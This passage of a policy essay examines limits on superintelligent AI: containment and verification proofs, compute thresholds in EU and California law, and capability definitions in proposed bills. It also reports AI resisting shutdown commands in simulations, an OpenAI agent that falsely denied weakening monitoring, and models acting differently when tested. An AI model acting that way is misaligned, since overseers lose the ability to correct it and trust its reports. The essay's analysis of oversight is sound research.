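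A similar approach might work for the AI model itself. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI from parts that provably always halt. One pass through a typical neural network always halts because it takes a fixed number of operations. In principle someone could check every possible input, but an input of only 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Filtering the output to replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default takes much less computation. The guarantee of halting can fail when a developer runs the model in a loop, as agents do, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the loop to stop. Their filter still needs a way to recognise harmful output, which they name as the main practical difficulty.

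A similar problem arises for machines that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether it will remain safe after its next change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also shows that, for any procedure that accepts or rejects upgrades, there is a possible upgrade that is good if rejected and bad if accepted.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is too strong if it refers to particular systems. If the hospital pump rewrote its own daily maximum every night, always to a number from five to ten, its behaviour would never stop changing, but it would provably never order more than ten doses. The conclusion holds for systems that may change themselves in any way, and a limit could forbid such unrestricted change. Gumbau Mezquita also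 grants that people can, in principle, verify one fixed system at one moment. A regulator could therefore require each new version of a machine to wait until someone has checked it, which would make recursive self-improvement much slower.

### Provably safe AI

The proof about the pump concerned a count inside a computer. It did not show that ten doses are safe for a patient with failing kidneys, or that the motor delivers only one dose when the program orders one. To prove that a machine will not harm people, someone has to define harm formally and describe how the machine's outputs affect the world.

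Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want researchers to attempt this. The systems they propose have a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous machine, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. (This example supports theory more than it supports proof, since 0.4% is not zero.)

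Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call this the only path to controllable AI. Their best argument is that people can use a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Finding the proof may take a superintelligence, but cheap, simple hardware can check it, and no machine can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is. People could therefore demand proofs from an AI they distrust. Software would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and chips would not run anything that lacked one. DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety.

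Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks, whose workings look "far too messy" for easy verification. AI would help turn what the networks have learned into ordinary, provable code. The plan depends on replacing the technology the industry uses, and nobody has converted a frontier model in this way.

Harm is also difficult to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it.

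The world model may be harder still. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proofs about biology would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". This objection is convincing for a DNA synthesis machine that must refuse every harmful sequence, because nobody can predict what an arbitrary sequence will do in a human body. It is much weaker for a machine that must refuse only a fixed list of known pathogens, because reliably comparing a sequence with the list requires hardly any biology. But the list would not stop someone who used AI to design a new virus.

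Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can weaken quickly. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, it falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. The second reply is that an AI could seize control only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. Even if so, people might not have such a model or be able to check it. A proof of safety also has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to understand only one that works. The third reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies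 on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but the proof may still fail in the real world if any of them is false.

### What machine-checked proofs by AI change

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hardest. The best result they cited came from a Meta system that could prove 82.6% of the theorems in MetaMath, a library of machine-checked mathematics. By late 2026 AI was producing machine-checked proofs of major new results in research mathematics, so their forecast about proving has held up well.

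Provably correct cryptography, compilers and operating-system kernels are already in use, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), but verification remains rare in production systems. The main obstacle has been the expert labour it requires, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make verification practical on a large scale.

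Making proofs easier to produce does little for the second step. "Do not harm people" lacks the exact statement that a mathematical conjecture has, so an AI could prove flawlessly that a program meets a specification that omits something important. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". No machine will solve the halting problem either, however good it becomes at proving theorems.

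For now, verification looks most useful for the equipment that surrounds a model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time, or that have a remote off switch. None of these requires defining harm. A verified sandbox could stop a model from escaping through a software flaw, but it would not help if a staff member connected the model to the internet by mistake.

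### Perfect control and adequate control

Other writers combine the containment proof with further results to argue that control is impossible in general. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider gives five reasons why nobody can have it:

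- Incompleteness: some orders contradict themselves, so no machine can obey them all.
- Indeterminacy: people have no agreed moral code that a programmer could write down.
- Incorrigibility: a machine may resist correction or shutdown if that serves its goal.
- Unverifiability: a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness, so a machine cannot fully prove that a more powerful successor is reliable.
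- Incomputability: this is the containment proof of Alfonseca and colleagues.

These claims differ in kind. Incorrigibility, for instance, is a design problem. Haider cites simulations in which badly chosen rewards led an AI to ignore shutdown commands, but the simulations do not show that every design would fail. The definition is also stricter than control requires. Nobody can predict the next move of a strong chess program, yet a simple rule checker between the program and the board guarantees that the move will be legal.

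In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint of the work cited earlier, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines giving a machine the contradictory order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This proves that no machine can obey every possible order, but the failure is harmless. The machine can report that the order makes no sense, as a soldier would, and remain under control in every way that matters.

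Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) also rely on strict definitions in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can have all three properties. However, a system that does worse than humans on even one task does not count as generally intelligent under their definition, and such a system could still be extremely useful or extremely dangerous.

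Proving that perfect control is impossible does not prove that adequate control is impossible, unless the remaining risk must be large or no risk is acceptable. The theorems do not show that the risk must be large. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate methods might, at best, leave an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Haider therefore recommends imperfect containment, with monitoring while the system runs and people who can intervene.

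Yampolskiy instead demands complete safety, as described earlier. But the 2020 preprint allows for an equilibrium in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and describes the resulting system as very beneficial with "only a limited degree of risk". If such a system is possible, then so is partial safety, and the remaining disagreement is about how much risk is tolerable, which no theorem can settle.

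A small risk can still be too high, though. If a machine had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over a century would be almost 10%. Nobody has shown that people could get the risk from a superintelligence even that low, and the tests available in 2026 could not confirm it. Adequate control of a superintelligence may be possible, but it has not been proven, which is a good reason for caution.

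The theorems are also an odd basis for opposing limits. They concern the difficulty of certifying a machine as safe, and a government can refuse permission to build one without first determining whether it would be safe. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a proof that alignment is impossible could help. It would make it more likely that people "can all coordinate to not build dangerous AI systems", since nobody wants an unaligned one.

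## Limits set by the computing power used in training

A rule that requires permission to build certain machines has to identify them before anyone can test them. Laws in the European Union and California do this by the amount of computation used in training, and each attaches duties to general-purpose models above a set threshold. Neither law bans those models, but a ban could also use a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

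### Why regulators count computation

A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before the model exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that companies plan large training runs and allocate the hardware in advance. A company therefore knows early whether a run will exceed the threshold, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out. The Commission also considered listing the abilities that make a model general-purpose, but judged that a precise list was not feasible. It instead used computation, a single number that rises with both the size of the model and the amount of training data.

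The other reason is that computation has tracked capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, tested how closely by estimating models' training computation from their scores on standard tests, with the known figures hidden. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly good for a quantity that varies by factors of thousands between models. Some errors were larger, such as the estimate for DeepSeek-V2, which was 4.6 times too high. However, Epoch AI used only models with broadly modern training methods and left out models that reason at length before answering. The result shows that computation tracks capability within one generation of technology, but it is little evidence of how the relationship changes between generations.

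### Counting the FLOP of one model

For many language models, a simple formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

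Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI puts its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model is therefore at almost four times the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP and at 38% of California's line of 10²⁶. To reach California's line with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. A much smaller model in the Commission's guidelines, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the 10²³ at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose.

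A developer can also calculate the number of training operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 23 days to reach the EU's threshold and about 234 days to reach California's, so no developer would reach either by accident.

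The European Commission accepts estimates of training computation within 30% of the true figure and has rules for what to count in difficult cases. If a company generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments that only its staff learned from. Some of these rules are debatable, but a company can follow them. The first premise's claim that nobody can write a limit that others could check is therefore weak here, at least on whether such a limit can be written.

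### What the two laws require

The EU's AI Act places fairly light duties on providers of all general-purpose models. They must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risks include loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

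A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it can't cite its own safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after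 release, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its line of 10²⁶ FLOP matches the one in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A summary in the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties:

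- Every developer above the line must publish a transparency report, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk.
- A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
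- Large developers that fail to comply face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York and Illinois have similar laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose additions to SB 53, such as outside evaluators at AI companies. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published its recommendations on 18 November.

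### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI lists 33 published models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that threshold. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher, and probably much higher. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

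Far fewer models are known to exceed 10²⁶. The list contains two, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), but the Claude figure is speculative and the true one may be below 10²⁶. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶, which brings the total to at least two models and probably three. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, so the leading models of late 2026 are probably above 10²⁶ too, but there is no reliable public count.

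These numbers are uncertain because outsiders often have to guess. Only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch AI's "high-precision" label. Developers have exact records, but regulators rely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to check the reported figures. This is a problem of verification more than of definition.

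### How quickly a fixed line ages

Over time, developers learn to produce the same capability with less computation by improving training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. They often measure it by picking a test score, finding the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and calculating how quickly the required computation falls.

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low estimate comes from Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studies pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Barnett's own institute, MIRI, gives the high estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. Its estimate depends heavily on the statistic used, since the same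 data give a factor of 60 as a weighted average over different capability levels but only 16 as a median.

Other estimates fall in between. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold drop per year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of about 10, but its individual results range from 2 to 400, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. It seems safe to say that the requirement falls severalfold each year, but the estimates are too uncertain to support a more precise figure.

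If the computing power needed to train a system with a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that now requires 10²⁶ FLOP will require 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years. The requirement will fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the original amount, after log 100 ÷ log r years.

| Yearly reduction | Basis | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
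| 3 times | Ho | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 times | MIRI, forecast for the next year | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, highest estimate | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Developers could thus match the capability of a model just above California's line today with a model below the EU's line within about seven months to two years. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would keep that capability out of reach for only one to four years, unless it also restricted research or the authorities lowered the line.

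Barnett thinks that rules based on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100, which is much more powerful than a consumer GPU, performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations in a year at half its peak speed. If the trends continued, that would be enough to produce a capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight years at the low rate and just over two at the high rate. This is a rough estimate, and nobody knows whether the trends will last that long.

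There is some reason to think algorithmic progress would slow under a strict limit on training computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from a few inventions that help more as training runs grow. The clearest case is the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern is general, developers confined to small runs would gain less from new methods than the averages suggest.

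That would favor limits, but the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the main conclusions rest on extrapolating from there to 10²³. Epoch AI also observes that in the year before February 2026, models improved without much growth in training computation, which better data probably explains more easily.

### Inference, distillation and new training methods

A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, and this takes no extra training. A model that is harmless when it computes for a minute might therefore be dangerous when it computes for a month, even though the computing power used to train it hasn't changed. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model does when it is used. This gap matters most for models below the training threshold. For models above it,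 the EU's duties last for the model's whole life, so the Commission can ask the provider what happens when the model reasons for longer.

Dangerous amounts of inference might still need large clusters, and Barnett suggests that authorities already monitoring those clusters for training could then monitor inference too. This may not help for long, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance through inference has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

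Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "parent", which takes much less computation than training the student from scratch. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. The Commission's guidelines let the developer leave the parent's training out of the student's total. If the parent took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the ratio were the same, the student would take only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The ratio for a modern frontier model may be quite different.

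This is more worrying when a different developer makes the student and leaves out the parent's safeguards than when one careful company makes both models, because the law already requires that company to study the parent.

Some very capable models have been below the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) as near the frontier in late 2025. Ranking the leading models by training computation can also put them in the wrong order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

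New training methods mainly make the computation used in training harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many long attempts at a problem before each update to its weights, and the formula 6 × P × D leaves those attempts out. Both laws count reinforcement learning towards the total, so developers have to add it from their hardware records. Outsiders can rarely calculate it, because companies publish little about this stage. More speculatively, a new approach to AI might need so little computation that no practical threshold would cover it.

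A specialised model that could design a dangerous virus but do little else might fall below both thresholds. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. Lowering the thresholds would not help, because neither law treats narrow models as general-purpose.

### Thresholds as a first filter

These problems are not decisive, because defenders of thresholds usually want them to select models for closer examination, not to measure danger by themselves. Even *Beyond Training*, which criticizes thresholds, considers them useful for this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they put little burden on the industry, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A threshold can also trigger an audit before a run starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that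 tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody thought to test for. A compute threshold would still select a large new model that had such dangers.

The consequences of misclassifying a model depend on how the law treats models above the compute threshold. If developers only have to write reports and run tests, including a harmless model by mistake wastes some money and staff time, so legislators can set the threshold low. If the law bans models above the threshold, each such mistake deprives the public of a useful product, and legislators will face strong pressure to raise it.

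Regulators can also change the threshold, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising them makes sense for a law like the AI Act, which defines its target as whichever models are currently the most advanced.

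A law aimed at a particular danger instead needs a threshold that falls over time. If a capability is dangerous when it takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce, it is at least as dangerous when more people can produce it with 10²⁵. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. Since one threshold cannot serve both purposes, a law could have two, with a rising one for models that may have new capabilities and a falling one for capabilities already known to be dangerous.

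Legislators could schedule reductions in the threshold in advance, but they would have to guess the rate. If they started at 10²⁶ operations and divided by three each year, the threshold after two years would be 1.1 × 10²⁵. If algorithmic progress was actually tenfold a year, the capability that first required 10²⁶ operations would by then require only 10²⁴, and developers could use 11 times that much without crossing the threshold. If legislators instead divided by 60 each year to be safe, the threshold after two years would be 2.8 × 10²², which a hundred H100 chips could reach in about a week. The rule would then cover a great many companies and universities, and lose the advantage of burdening only a few. A schedule can therefore probably keep a threshold useful for some years, but not indefinitely unless progress slows.

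The EU could move quickly, because the Commission may change the threshold and add other measures without a new law, but it has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

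The remaining option is to combine computation with other tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A second measure can correct some of the first one's mistakes. SB 53's revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties, but it also spares a small company with a dangerous model. The Commission's power to designate models is better suited to catching those that a computation threshold misses, since it could cover a model like DeepSeek-R1 despite the low total computation used to train it. But the Commission would first need evidence of what the model can do, and no one can test a model until its developer has built it.

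## Limits set by how capable a machine is

A capability threshold can cover a dangerous model even if training it took little computation. But legislators have to define the forbidden ability, and examiners then have to judge whether a particular machine has it. Definitions of superintelligence proposed in 2025 and 2026 differ so much that one covers no existing machine and another covers every spam filter.

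### A petition, a bill and an executive order

The Statement on Superintelligence, a petition of October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its supporters, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted these conditions in a draft bill on data centres. A criminal law would have to define its terms more precisely than a petition does, because American courts may strike it down if people cannot tell what it forbids.

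Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a law in September 2026, with prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty". Its definition of superintelligence changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

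The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed six days after the bill appeared, uses nearly the same word as the bill but with a different meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead. Mondaq explains that the new term takes over the existing legal meaning of AI, which includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.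 Trump objected to the old term because "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The order does not change existing statutes, so it neither bans nor permits anything new. But it told the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence within 60 days, by 28 November. No draft seems to have become public by early December. Mondaq expects that a new definition might extend to "extraordinary frontier technology" and that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards. Until Congress acts, anyone who drafts an American ban on superintelligence has to define the word with unusual care, because a reader who used the government's meaning would think the ban covered all AI.

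### Two test cases

Two imaginary machines show how far these definitions differ. The first proves theorems better than any mathematician but can do nothing else. The second is a general agent that does almost any office job about as well as an average employee but does no job better.

| Definition | Mathematics system | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not covered | Not covered |
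| Sanders and Casar, early summary | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Not covered | Not covered, unless speed or numbers count |
| Executive Order 14434 | Covered | Covered |

The early summary covers the general agent because it includes any system that matches humans. It would probably also have covered some models already on sale, which may be why the sponsors changed it. The later wording leaves those models out, but it no longer mentions systems that are easy to modify. A company might then keep a model just below the limit and push it over with a few days of extra training.

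Even the later version doesn't specify which humans the machine has to exceed. The word "human" could mean the average adult or the best specialist in each subject, and a machine that beats average adults in most subjects is far less capable than one that beats every specialist. The count of domains is also open to manipulation. Suppose an agency lists 20 domains and a machine beats the best humans in nine of them, including mathematics. That is fewer than half, so the machine is legal. If the agency splits mathematics into four domains and the machine leads in all four, it now leads in 12 of 23, and the same machine is illegal.

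The number of copies also matters. One copy of the general agent is no more dangerous than an office worker, but a million copies working day and night could do things that no group of people could. The attack on Hugging Face in July involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A workable law would have to specify whether a "system" means one copy or all the copies that work together.

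In April 2026, OpenAI defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI", gentic.news reports. This sensibly allows for the tools people have, but the definition works only if it also specifies which AI they may use. If they may use the system being tested, they can copy its answers and do at least as well, so no machine would ever qualify.

A legal definition is still possible despite these problems. Legislatures often enact a broad standard and leave an agency to make it precise, and the Sanders bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that could do this. Timing is the more serious problem, because an agency that waits until a machine outperforms everyone at nearly everything will be trying to ban a machine that already exists. Vinge's and Russell's arguments about containment would then apply.

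The bill's second test, the ability to disempower humanity, could in principle apply to a narrow system that designs plagues as well as to a general one. Nobody can test for this ability directly, because a system could only demonstrate it by disempowering humanity. Examiners instead need to test for lesser abilities that appear earlier and can be tested safely.

### Lists of warning signs

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Sanders bill would ban superintelligence as well as systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits.

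The objection is largely right about deception. Any chatbot that can write a detective story can write a lie, and OpenAI has already reported an agent that falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring. A ban on the capacity to deceive would therefore cover practically every language model. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, so the sponsors presumably want to ban something narrower, such as a tendency to deceive the people who supervise the system. That would be much harder to test, because a model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

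The help a model gives people in making weapons is a better candidate for a limit. Examiners can ask two groups of volunteers to make a harmless stand-in for a weapon, giving one group the model and the other only a search engine, and compare how far each gets. They would still have to decide how large a difference is too large, but they could measure it before the model was released to the public.

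A list also gives people a reason to design around it. In 1994 the United States banned semi-automatic assault weapons by naming models and listing features, such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers responded by making similar rifles without those features. Lists work better when removing the listed item also removes the danger. A rifle is just as deadly without a bayonet mount, but an AI model that really cannot help with a biological weapon is safer in that respect.

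Bills with broad lists can lose support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which favours an enforceable AI deal with China, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Red lines raise the same choice between exact wording and relevance. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

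The participants were divided, however, on whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it represents. A rule against "autonomous self-improvement" describes the feared outcome accurately, but people can argue endlessly about whether a system has broken it. One participant pointed out that any AI project already involves some automatic optimisation of code.

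A professor in the study offered a much more concrete milestone that anyone could check, a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without an error. But 15 participants distinguished the ability to carry out research from the ability to think of good research ideas, and most of them expected the latter to be harder. A red line at this milestone might therefore stop a probably harmless model that passes the coding test but cannot direct a research programme. It might also miss a model with excellent research judgement that fails the test because of a trivial mistake.

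Another participant, at a frontier company, worried about timing and expected any threshold chosen in advance to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. A participant who had left such a company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a reasonable defence of them, because although a crude rule makes mistakes, everyone can see what it requires, and a company can't argue its way out of it as easily as it might persuade a sympathetic official.

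Almost all the participants favoured measures based on transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds, often saying so without being asked. Reports and thresholds can work together, though, because a government can't respond to a company crossing a threshold unless it knows about it.

The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how many accept them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations and personal contacts. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus. The interviews also took place a year before the incidents and appeals of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

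### OpenAI's moving limit

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026, set out in the essay by Altman and Brockman, would replace a permanent limit with a series of temporary ones. Its first principle is that the limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people can rise as people become more confident in safety techniques and "as human capabilities grow". Its second is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each successive capability threshold.

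The limit under the first principle depends on whether human capabilities include what people can do with AI tools, which the essay leaves open. If they do, each better tool raises the permitted level for the next one, and the limit could rise indefinitely while people understood less and less. If they include only what people can do unaided, better tools would hardly change the limit.

The second principle is closer to a usable rule. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which has declined as models have become more capable. Under such a rule, companies would need better monitoring before they were allowed to build a more capable model, so they would have a commercial reason to work on it.

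OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, for locating the thresholds. The essay calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had argued for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also disclosed the scores of the company's own models.

### How to calculate perplexity

The test uses text that was not in the training data. If the text has N tokens, and p₁, p₂, … p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

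log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Developers also call the log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model predicts a text of four tokens and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product of these probabilities is 0.01, and its natural logarithm is about −4.61. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives a log-perplexity of 1.15, and e^1.15 gives a perplexity of about 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens.

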